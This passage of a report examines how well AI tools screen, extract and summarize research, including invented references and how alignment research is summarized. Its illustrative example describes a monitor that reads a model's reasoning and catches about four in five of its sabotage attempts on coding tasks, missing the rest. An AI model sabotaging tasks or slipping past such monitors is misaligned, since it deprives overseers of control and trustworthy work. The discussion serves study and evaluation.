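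The revised otto-SR abstract adds a test of risk-of-bias ratings on 345 studies. Agreement with the reference ratings, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.98 for RoB 2. Nyrhi and colleagues' four models scored between 0.17 and 0.45 on the same statistic, so the choice of statistic can't explain the gap. Better prompts might explain some of it. Another likely reason is that the otto-SR team first had adjudicators correct the original reviewers' ratings, whereas Nyrhi and colleagues used published ratings unchanged. Correcting the ratings removes human mistakes from the reference, but where reviewers could reasonably disagree, the result depends on how the adjudicators worked.

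In the Cochrane test, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional studies may have been published after the original searches. With the new data, two of the 12 reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it, but as the worked example of a living review showed, significance is a poor guide to whether an estimate has changed much. The result is still impressive if the human checks were sound. It supports using a system like this to find overlooked and recent studies for people to verify, more than it supports publishing the system's results unchecked.

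### Results from other automated systems

Other teams have since tested similar systems, with weaker results. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from meta-analyses in Nature Portfolio journals and used 86 of them for testing. Three models (GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) received the question, the criteria and 200 abstracts from a search that had found 92 percent of the eligible articles on average. Their reports listed only 48 to 51 percent of the eligible articles. When GPT-5.4 received only eligible articles, it still listed just 48 percent of them.

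This is a harder task than otto-SR's, because each model had to choose the studies and write the report in one step, without the full texts. But a version in which GPT-5.4 screened the articles first did no better. It kept 49 percent of the eligible articles its search had found. These results are consistent with otto-SR's, but they show that a capable model may not screen well without a carefully designed process around it.

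In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) compared their system of the same name with a human meta-analysis on whether language models are more persuasive than people. The system included five of the seven studies in the human review and three others, one of which was irrelevant. Its pooled Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation, was 0.143 (95 percent interval 0.059 to 0.226), compared with 0.020 in the human review.

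Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the two estimates differ by less than 0.20. But 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, so that tolerance would let a system report a small effect where people had found none. Here the human reviewers found almost no difference, while the system found a statistically significant advantage for language models, with an interval that excludes the human estimate. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the search. But a line fitted to the seven effects that appeared in both analyses had a slope of 1.62, when a slope of 1 would be expected if the system had reproduced the human figures. The slope is uncertain with so few effects, but it suggests that extraction or calculation contributed too.

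The developers of *meta-pipe* presented their system in June 2026 without accuracy results. They were still testing it against published Cochrane reviews.

### Cochrane's CESAR study

These studies use different papers, answer keys and human comparison groups, so their scores don't show which tool a reviewer should choose. The scores also go out of date quickly. For example, Nyrhi's and Gandhi's teams both tested models in spring 2025 and published in 2026. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89 percent of respondents had used an automation tool for reviews, but many had abandoned one. The biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed.

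*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, by Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), is the protocol for a study in which Cochrane will test AI tools in about 15 updates of its own reviews. The study is modeled on an adaptive platform trial, in which investigators test several treatments against one shared control group, drop those that do badly and add new ones without starting again. PRINCIPLE and ACTIV-6, two of the large trials that tested ivermectin, used this design.

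CESAR will compare the usual human process with AI-assisted and fully automated versions of title-and-abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Researchers will allocate AI tools to reviews at random. They will also repeat the automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results are stable. They will count errors and measure how those errors change the meta-analysis and the certainty rating. Cochrane describes this as the first study to quantify those effects.

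The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and five others are in reserve. According to Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a tool must be dropped if it crosses either boundary in the table.

| Measure | Drop if the estimate is | Drop if even the favorable end of the 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
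| Full-text screening specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | below 90% | below 98% |
| Major extraction errors | above 3% | above 2.5% |

The second boundary allows for small samples. A tool that keeps 18 of 20 eligible papers could stay in use, because its true sensitivity might well be above 95 percent. A tool that keeps 180 of 200 has the same estimated sensitivity but would have to be dropped, because the larger sample makes a true value of 95 percent implausible.

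CESAR's sensitivity boundaries come from a survey of what people expect of AI, and the ones for extraction are higher than human performance. In Gartlehner and colleagues' earlier study, extraction sensitivity was 89.4 percent with AI and 86.5 percent without it, so neither method would have met them. CESAR could therefore drop a tool that does better than its human control group. To avoid this, the researchers could judge tools mainly against the control group and use the survey figures only as a guide.

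The design suits tools that change every few months. Once people have screened papers and extracted data for a review, researchers can run a new tool on the same papers and compare its output with the human work, without recruiting a new control group or writing a new protocol. However, a model released after the review is published may have been trained on the answers. A vendor can also change the model behind a tool partway through the study, so researchers need to record versions and dates.

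CESAR is still small for a study that may guide Cochrane's recommendations. It uses a convenience sample of reviews, and its planned analysis is exploratory. It also has a possible conflict of interest because its leader, Gartlehner, works at RTI International, which bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. The slides disclose this, and the shared protocol and fixed boundaries leave less room for favoritism. The planned duration is six to eight months. In October 2026, Tahmasebi and colleagues, members of the CESAR team, wrote that reviewers still had no reliable, continuously updated answer to how well the tools work in real conditions.

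### RAISE and the rules on disclosure

Cochrane chose the CESAR tools from 48 developer proposals, partly by how well they followed RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for people who build, evaluate and use such tools. Nested Knowledge scored 8 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, otto-SR 7 and Laser AI 6. These scores measure responsible practice and can't replace an accuracy test. Laser AI still finished in the top two because Cochrane also considered validation, data protection, copyright and technical fit with its software.

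Cochrane's rules for authors follow the same principles. In 2025, Cochrane issued a position statement with three other organizations that oversee evidence syntheses: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigor of the review. They remain responsible for the whole review, must keep AI under human oversight, and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgments. This would include using a model to screen papers or rate risk of bias, even if a person approves each decision.

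Readers of a review that used AI need to know the model version, the date, the prompt and what people checked, because the tool's name alone is not very informative. In Li, Mathrani and Susnjak's test, accuracy on the same five insomnia trials was 62 percent with GPT-4o and 75 percent with o3, and for some models the choice of prompt mattered even more. Authors can also check a random sample of the model's work by hand and publish the error rate, which is better evidence about that review than a benchmark score.

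## AI-written summaries of research

Most people who use AI to keep up with research give a chatbot a paper and ask for the main findings, or ask a search assistant a question and get a few paragraphs with citations, rather than run a systematic review. These summaries can overstate what a study found or leave out studies that would have changed the answer. They can also cite papers that don't support the claim or don't exist. Fixing one of these errors often doesn't fix the others, so a summary whose references are all real may still omit half of the evidence.

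### Overstated results

Suppose an alignment paper reports that, in 120 coding tasks, a monitoring program that read one model's reasoning flagged 78 percent of its sabotage attempts. A chatbot could summarize this as "Monitoring a model's reasoning detects sabotage." Readers would not learn that the program missed 22 percent of the attempts, or that the researchers tested only one model on one kind of task. Changing "flagged" to "detects" also turns one experiment's result into a claim about monitoring in general. The chatbot might go further and write "Developers should monitor their models' reasoning," which is advice the researchers never gave. A somewhat longer sentence could keep the limits: "In one test on coding tasks, monitoring one model's reasoning caught about four in five sabotage attempts."

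Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) counted changes of this kind in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles. They called a conclusion generalized if it made a claim about a whole category without a quantity (such as "parental warmth is protective"), described results in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared how many summaries and how many originals contained such a conclusion.

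Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 did. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts did, first when the prompt only asked for a summary and then when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
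| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95 percent interval 1.11 to 3.26), and every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt never mentioned scope, and a model can leave out a study's limits without stating anything plainly false. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, which at least targets the problem of scope. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent.

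Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, the digest for clinicians that had covered the mask review. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined had 4.85 times the odds (3.06 to 7.70) of containing a generalized conclusion that the human-written summaries had. The human writers are experts writing for other experts, and a university press office might well have generalized more often.

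Peters and Chin-Yee describe the gap as "nearly five times more likely", but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences in probability when an outcome is common. For example, LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 against the original abstracts, but the share of generalized conclusions rose only about four and a half times, from 20 to 89 percent.

The measure also depends heavily on tense. In all eight conditions with a detailed breakdown, which cover the older models, the same number of summaries introduced a generalized conclusion as changed from the past to the present tense. Some of these changes are nearly harmless. One abstract reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats, and the summary stated that it does not increase them. Other changes could mislead a doctor. A trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood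 sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for these patients, though the trial's conclusion did not mention safety.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing research because its models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is weak evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalized conclusions. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, and its difference from the originals was just large enough to be significant.

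The last of these tests took place in March 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models, so the percentages are out of date. So is the finding that newer models overgeneralized more, to which ChatGPT-4.5 was already an exception. But a reader can easily check any model's summary for these errors by comparing its main sentence with the paper's to see whether the numbers, the population and the tense are the same.

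### Missing studies

Readers can check a summary of one paper against the paper itself, but when a search assistant answers a question from many papers, they can't see which ones it missed. Researchers measure these omissions by giving the assistant the question from a finished systematic review and comparing the studies it finds with those in the review.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, did this with four reviews in February and March 2025. They used the review mode of Elicit, a commercial research assistant that searches more than 126 million papers in the Semantic Scholar database. Elicit picks the 500 papers that seem most relevant to a question, then scores each one against eligibility criteria, which Lau and Golder adjusted to match the original reviews. The middle column of numbers below adds up their counts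 of what Elicit found and then rejected.

| Review | Eligible papers known | Among Elicit's 500 | On Elicit's final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 27 | 16 |
| Cost-effectiveness of promoting exercise | 51 | 24 | 13 |
| Drugs to widen blood vessels in fertility treatment | 52 | 40 | 36 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 | 16 |

Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for the original searches. Most of the loss came before screening, because 91 of the 206 eligible papers were not among the 500 that went to screening. At least 76 of those 91 were in Semantic Scholar, which Elicit searches, so it missed them mainly because of how it ranked papers. Elicit also made mistakes in screening. It accepted nine exercise studies from before 2015, which the criteria excluded, and rejected an eligible paper on breast reconstruction because it scored exactly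 4.8 and the cutoff required a score above 4.8.

Before screening, about 6 percent of the papers Elicit found were eligible, slightly less than the 7.55 percent for the original searches. Lau and Golder report a much higher precision for Elicit, 41.8 percent, because they compare Elicit's list after screening with the original searches' results before screening. The 94.5 percent figure also overstates the share of eligible papers that the original searches found, because the count of known eligible papers leaves out any that both methods missed.

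Still, Elicit found 11 eligible papers that the original searches had missed. Four were fertility trials absent from both MEDLINE and Embase, the two databases medical reviewers rely on most. Elicit is therefore useful alongside conventional searches, though a poor replacement for them.

Deep-research tools search repeatedly and assess many candidates before they write, but they can still miss relevant studies. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* tested ChatGPT's deep-research mode on literature about dental implants. The tool selected 13 articles. Eleven were among the 23 that human reviewers had judged relevant, a sensitivity of 47.8 percent, and the other two did not exist. The search and selection took the tool 19 minutes and the two reviewers 13 and 15 hours.

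A later model did no better at matching human reviewers. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and three specialized assistants between August 2025 and January 2026 on four questions about a type of pacemaker therapy. For each question, they asked ChatGPT-5, with web search available, for the same number of clinical studies as a good systematic review had included. Its lists and the reviews' lists overlapped by 42 percent. The other studies it found may have been worth reading, but anyone who used it alone would have missed much of what the reviewers had found.

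The same study has the best recent evidence in favor of these tools. Di Febo and colleagues asked for only ten references, and three specialists rated the articles without knowing which tool had found each one. The specialists rated 90 percent of ChatGPT-5's references as clinically relevant and included 60 percent in their list of key references. Scite, the weakest tool, managed 20 and 10 percent. The specialists could choose only from articles that the tools or the reviews had found, so these figures measure relevance, not completeness. Ten good papers are enough to get oriented in a subject, but a reviewer who is pooling results needs the rest too.

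The papers a tool misses may also differ from the ones it finds. The articles ChatGPT-5 found had a median of 130 citations, compared with 31 for those from the PubMed searches. Well-known papers are often the right ones for answering a short question, but a living review also needs last month's studies that nobody has cited yet. Tools can also miss well-known papers. *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* describes an attempt in early 2025 to have four deep-research tools write a review of what eye measurements can reveal about general health. Some drafts left out landmark papers, so the researchers added a list of essential citations to the prompt.

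Repeating an AI search may return different papers. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, ran four AI tools sixteen times in all and compared up to 20 results per run with a librarian's search. Questions in ordinary language often returned too few papers, and these overlapped little with the librarian's results. Rewriting the questions as search strings with terms such as AND and OR produced more records that could be checked, but the results still changed between runs. A list can therefore be unreliable even when every record in it is correct. This is a problem for a living review, where a paper that first appears in this month's search should be a new one.

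The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a website that tracks tests like these, gives each short claim about AI search tools its own page with links to sources. The claims include caveats. For example, the wiki calls high ratings for two search tools preliminary because agreement among the raters was poor, and it notes that one tool's performance figures come from its vendor. It also concludes that no AI tool has proved better in general than conventional library search. The format might suit other fast-moving fields because maintainers can revise one claim without reissuing a whole review.

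Specialists disagree about how far to use the tools. *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* (Wills, 2026) draws on experience of designing review searches to argue that AI can't replace any step without lowering a review's quality. For example, checking a search string that AI had translated for another database would probably take as long as translating it by hand. Aaron Tay, who writes a newsletter for librarians, argues in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* that critics judge the tools too much by the standards of systematic reviews and overlook their best current use, the ordinary literature review. Both views fit the results, because a tool that finds about half of the eligible studies can't be the only search for a meta-analysis, but many ordinary literature reviews aren't meant to find every study.

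### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation can also point to a real paper on the right subject that does not support the claim citing it. If a summary stated that masks don't work and cited the Cochrane review, only someone who read the review would notice that it evaluated the promotion of mask-wearing and did not rule out a modest benefit.

*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the answers that appear above general web search results. In that analysis, one claim in nine had no support in its sources. If errors were independent, a summary with ten claims would have only about a 31 percent chance of being fully supported. In practice errors probably cluster, so more summaries would have none and others would have several.

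An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model may have learned it elsewhere. The figure also may not apply to summaries of research. Google's system answers general questions from a wide range of web pages, while a research assistant works from papers, which usually state their findings more exactly but are harder to read. Readers can estimate the rate for a particular tool by checking twenty of its cited sentences against the sources. Even if they find no unsupported sentences, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, so a check this small is more useful for identifying a bad tool than for confirming that a tool is good.

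### Invented references

References that don't exist are easier to count, and they have appeared in papers at the main machine learning conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI writing, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It reported 100 invented references in 53 papers, about one paper in 91. Three to five experts had reviewed each of those papers.

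Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault. In 66, everything was invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, four had a working link or identifier that led to a paper with a different title and authors, and two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname". The last had a plausible title that no real paper had used. It was about alignment research and credited "Nanda, N." with a 2023 article on reverse-engineering a component of GPT-2. Ansari notes that Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, had written similar articles that year. This might have made the reference more convincing to a reviewer who knew the field.

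The total depends on what counts as invented. One of the 27 mixed references was to a real paper, but with the wrong conference, two authors missing and one added. People made mistakes like that before language models existed. Di Febo and colleagues didn't count a reference as invented if they could still find the intended paper, and the NeurIPS total would be lower by that rule. GPTZero has an interest in a high count, and Ansari did the sorting alone. The 66 complete inventions are the firmest evidence.

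Invented references can spread, so a reference that appears in several papers isn't necessarily real. One nonexistent computer-vision paper cited at NeurIPS had already appeared in the reference list of another preprint's first version, which was later corrected. Ansari thinks a language model learned the false reference in training and repeated it, but the NeurIPS researchers could also have copied it themselves.

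Other conferences had the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from 2024 and 2025 at three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), including their workshops. Nearly 300 papers had at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist. Half of them were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, and more than 100 of those were outside its workshops. Ansari cites an analysis that found over 50 invented references in papers under review for ICLR 2026. Reviewers had scored some of these papers 8 out of 10.

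An audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million in 2.47 million biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000, The Decoder reports. The share of papers with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The NeurIPS rate was about five times the biomedical rate for 2025, though the two audits used different methods.

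These audits count the invented references that authors and reviewers failed to catch, so they don't measure how often a given model invents them. But the rate was still rising in early 2026, so better models had not solved the problem by then. Some authors may have used old or free models, and others may have asked for references without letting the model search.

### Searching before writing

A language model that answers from memory produces a reference in the same way as any other text, by predicting likely words. Retrieval-augmented systems find papers first and write from them. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, applied this approach to scientific literature, and most academic search assistants now use some form of it. A careful version has four steps:

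1. **Retrieve.** Software converts the question and the stored papers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. It then collects the papers closest to the question, so a search for "heart attack" can also find papers that use only "myocardial infarction".
2. **Rank.** A slower model compares each candidate with the question and keeps the best ones, because the model that writes the answer can use only a limited amount of text well.
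3. **Draft.** The writing model receives the selected passages, each with a label, and attaches a label to every claim it makes.
4. **Check.** Ordinary code confirms that each label belongs to a stored paper and builds the reference list from the database. A model or a person then judges whether the passage supports the sentence, and the system revises or deletes the sentences that fail.

In such a system the writing model never produces an author's name or a title, so it has little opportunity to invent a reference. Tay argues that most of the risk of fabrication becomes manageable once code forces the model to verify each claim against an independent source. The evidence fits this, as long as verification is required rather than optional. In Di Febo and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-5 had web search available but still invented references when asked for long lists on emerging topics. Presumably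 nothing prevented it from filling the rest of the list from memory.

The code also depends on the accuracy of the records it checks. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can acquire an entry if enough authors cite it. Tay warns that such entries, and errors copied across the web, can undermine the check. A system should therefore require the text of a paper, or at least its abstract, before citing it.

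Retrieval reduces wrong attribution but doesn't eliminate it, because a person or a program still has to judge whether a passage supports a sentence. It helps less with overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee gave their models the full text of every abstract, as perfect retrieval would have, and most of the models still broadened the conclusions. In the monitoring example, a lenient check would accept "Monitoring a model's reasoning detects sabotage", since the passage describes a monitor detecting sabotage. The check has to test separately whether the sentence keeps the numbers, population and conditions.

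Retrieval is worse at preventing omissions than other failures. Every ranking has a cutoff, and the model writing the summary can't mention papers that fall below it. A summary can cite five papers accurately and leave out a sixth that contradicts them. Publishers could make this worse because, as Tay points out, they have a commercial reason to withhold abstracts and full texts from the companies that build these tools.

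Good writing can hide how much human help an AI-written draft needed. OpenAI's tool wrote the best draft in the experiment on eye measurements, and *Deep Research Agents*, an overview of such tools in medicine, describes it as one that nonexperts could hardly tell from a human review. That is impressive for a few minutes' work, but the researchers had supplied the essential citations themselves.

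### Retracted papers

A retracted paper passes every check described so far, because it exists, the system has its text, and the text supports the sentence. The system's copy may also carry no warning. Hill's ivermectin meta-analysis still had no warning in August 2021, so a tool that summarized it faithfully then would have reported that the drug cut deaths by more than half. Tay has tested how eight retrieval tools handle retracted papers, and librarians choosing a tool could run a similar test with a few retracted papers from their own field.

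The direct way for a summary tool to catch retracted papers is to compare every reference with the Retraction Watch database, as Cochrane now does for its register of trials. The tool should repeat the comparison whenever someone opens a stored summary, because a journal may have retracted a cited paper since the tool wrote the summary. For a preprint, the tool also has to check the published version.

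Even this would not catch a review that pooled a retracted trial but was never retracted itself. To find the problem, a system would have to check the studies included in each review it cites, which requires a machine-readable list of those studies.

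## How alignment research summarizes itself now

People already write regular summaries of alignment research. The three largest are the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned; the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from other documents; and a yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety. The first two also cover risks that have little to do with alignment, such as fraud and job losses.

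### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began when governments meeting at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The second edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing by the think tank BISI.

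*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several rounds of review. A team of more than 30 writers drafts the text, and outside specialists comment on early versions. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, to companies and civil society groups, and to an advisory panel with one member each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to accept and make no policy recommendations. arXiv posted this edition nearly four months after it stopped accepting unreviewed surveys in computer science, so its moderators may have counted this process as peer review.

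Few journal articles get this much scrutiny, but reviewers who read a draft mostly see the evidence its writers chose. Bengio and colleagues explain how they draft and review the text, but don't give search terms, eligibility criteria or a method for weighing studies. They do say that they use evidence published before December 2025. A reader who notices that a study from before that date is missing can't tell whether the writers rejected it or never found it.

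In 2025 the team began to publish shorter Key Updates between editions, because AI changes a lot within a year. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they imply for risks. The full editions still go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition reports that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. As of December 2026, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

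The writers express uncertainty in ordinary words. They say it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, and they list gaps in the evidence in each section. They report that some economists expect new work to replace the work AI takes over, while others expect lower employment and wages, but they do not say how many hold each view. For the period up to 2030, they include forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

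They also warn that the evidence is uneven. It is robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but for risks from future systems it comes from modeling, laboratory studies and theory. This warning is useful, but it covers whole areas of research, whereas GRADE rates each finding. For example, the executive summary states without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, and a reader has to follow the references to learn how strong the evidence is. An asterisk marks references that come mainly from AI companies, which indicates a possible conflict of interest but not the quality of the study.

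### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* is the closest of the three to a systematic review. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to collect every general framework or taxonomy of AI risks and to sort the risks in them. By December 2025 they had 1,725 risk categories from 74 documents.

They registered a protocol in April 2024 and later disclosed that they had added two exclusion criteria after registering. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for records that combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "harm". Following up references and citations brought the total to 17,288 records. Two people independently screened titles and abstracts using active learning, and stopped after 7,945 records, leaving the other 9,343 unread.

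The screeners' main rule was to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row. With records in random order, that would only have ruled out an eligible share above about 6 percent. A good ranking makes the rule much safer, but the first ranking was poor. The screeners had required the software to show them four papers they already knew to be relevant, and it showed them three. Because of a bug, the fourth was several thousand places further down. They switched to another model, which put that paper among its first two suggestions, and continued until they again reached 50 irrelevant records in a row. The switch was a sensible repair, but they caught the problem only because they had chosen test papers in advance.

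Of the 43 documents in the first version, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following references and citations, and nine from experts. One person read the full texts, and a second checked 10 percent. Single reviewers also extracted and coded the risks, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that doing this twice would have reduced errors.

The database classifies each risk by its cause (whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release) and by the kind of harm, using seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. About 62 percent of the risks arise after release and 13 percent before, and only 7 percent of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting. These figures describe what people have written about. The database doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is. Frameworks also borrow from each other,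 so a risk that appears in 30 of them doesn't have 30 independent sources of support.

Slattery and colleagues call the Repository a living database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives its history:

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | about 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | about 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | about 600 |
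| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | about 200 |

(The categories add up to about 1,870, not 1,725, and the announcement doesn't explain the difference.)

The Repository meets only half of the definition of a living systematic review, because the team updates it but has not repeated the search. New documents come from a public form, from authors and from other experts. Between May 2024 and March 2025 the team accepted 22 of 44 suggestions, and from then until December 2025 it accepted 9 of 78. The lower acceptance rate could mean that fewer good frameworks are appearing or that people are suggesting worse ones, and only a new search would show which.

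Relying on suggestions also means some documents are added late. Five of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 dated from 2023 or 2024. One was a British government paper written for the Bletchley summit, and another was a large research agenda on aligning language models.

The schedule may have slipped as well. The MIT AI Risk Initiative committed in *Repository Updates* (2024) to adding new frameworks regularly, and it delivered two updates in 2025. It now aims for two a year, but in August 2026 its website guide for AI assistants still listed the December 2025 update as the latest. However, the team dates every version and promises to label the Repository as a static archive if it stops updating it, a step the covid review teams neglected.

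### The shallow reviews

The third summary is the most useful for finding out who is working on what. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third yearly edition, covers December 2024 to November 2025. Arb Research, a small consultancy, compiled it. It sorts about 800 links into some 70 research agendas, whereas the 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2023 edition about 200. The compilers attribute the increase both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search.

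The team collected all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, the papers of about 120 researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. They also took posts about AI on LessWrong, its larger sister site, and a less systematic selection from Twitter and conferences. This gave about 3,300 candidate links. A language model filtered them and assigned them to agendas, but it systematically left out relevant work, so people went through the links by hand, using a looser filter. Ten friends of the team read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

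The compilers call the review shallow because they are not specialists in most of its subjects and spent about two hours on each entry, or around 140 hours for 70 agendas. *meta-pipe* cites about 1,100 hours for a traditional review of a single question. The compilers leave out misuse, policy, security, general capability tests and anything that isn't public. They also warn that their coverage of critiques is probably poor and that a paper's absence is not strong evidence that it is unimportant.

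An entry typically gives the idea behind an agenda, the people, the funders, some critiques and a list of outputs, but it doesn't combine the results of those outputs. In Cochrane's terms this is an evidence map, and the two hours are more reasonable for a map than for a review.

Ten readers and 50 invited experts missed some errors that a reader who knew the work caught. In the comments, someone from AE Studio, which has its own entry, reported that three papers listed for the company had correct links but invented titles. A listed critique of the company's work did not exist, and its link still contained placeholder text. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors.

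### The three compared

| | International AI Safety Report | MIT AI Risk Repository | Shallow review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | None described | Registered in advance, with two later changes | None; methods published with the review |
| Stated search | No, only a cut-off date | Yes, run once in April 2024 | Yes, partly ad hoc |
| Two screeners | None described | For titles and abstracts; 10% of full texts | No; a language model, then a manual pass |
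| Appraisal of study quality | In prose, with no stated tool | None | None, but links to critiques |
| Certainty ratings | None; verbal descriptions and forecasts | None | None |
| Update schedule | Yearly so far, with shorter updates | Twice a year, from suggestions | Yearly |
| Correction log | None described; one version on arXiv | Dated list of versions | Public comments and a code repository |

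None of these summaries rates the certainty of its evidence. Only the International AI Safety Report makes a serious attempt to judge what the evidence shows, but it discloses the least about how its writers found that evidence. The Repository and the shallow review disclose more about their search methods, but they mostly record what exists.

The Repository and the shallow review also share a funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds several of the agendas the review covers. Slattery and colleagues state that the foundation had no part in their study. Still, a field with few summaries would be better off if they didn't share a funder.

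### Results that appear first on forums and company blogs

The Alignment Forum's founders wrote in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but they expected a forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review (the EA Forum reproduces the passage). Many researchers now post their work first on the Alignment Forum or an AI company's website, and sometimes nowhere else.

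This makes searching harder. The Repository's search covered Scopus and preprint servers, so a framework published only as a forum post could be included only through citations or a suggestion. *The Guardrail*, a free website that uses Gemini 3 Flash to select safety papers daily, draws on arXiv and two conferences. Its developer writes that the model "catches most things" but doesn't report its sensitivity. The same model did well on the sepsis reviews, but other models missed about half of the eligible software engineering papers.

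Differences in vocabulary also make papers hard to find, even in ordinary databases. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 conference papers and reports that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Both groups study whether people can understand a model's decisions, but safety researchers call this interpretability and ethics researchers call it transparency. A search for "AI safety" will therefore miss some of the ethics work. The divide is probably less sharp than the 83 percent suggests, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had matched keywords from both fields. The study also left out preprints, partly to avoid counting papers twice. Anyone reviewing alignment research will face the same problem when one experiment appears as a blog post, a preprint and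 a conference paper.

Posts are also less permanent than papers. An author can edit a post after others have cited it, and a company can rewrite or remove a page, so reviewers have to save dated copies. Readers may miss corrections, too. The complaint about invented titles was in the comments on LessWrong, so someone who had downloaded the shallow review as a spreadsheet would not have seen it.

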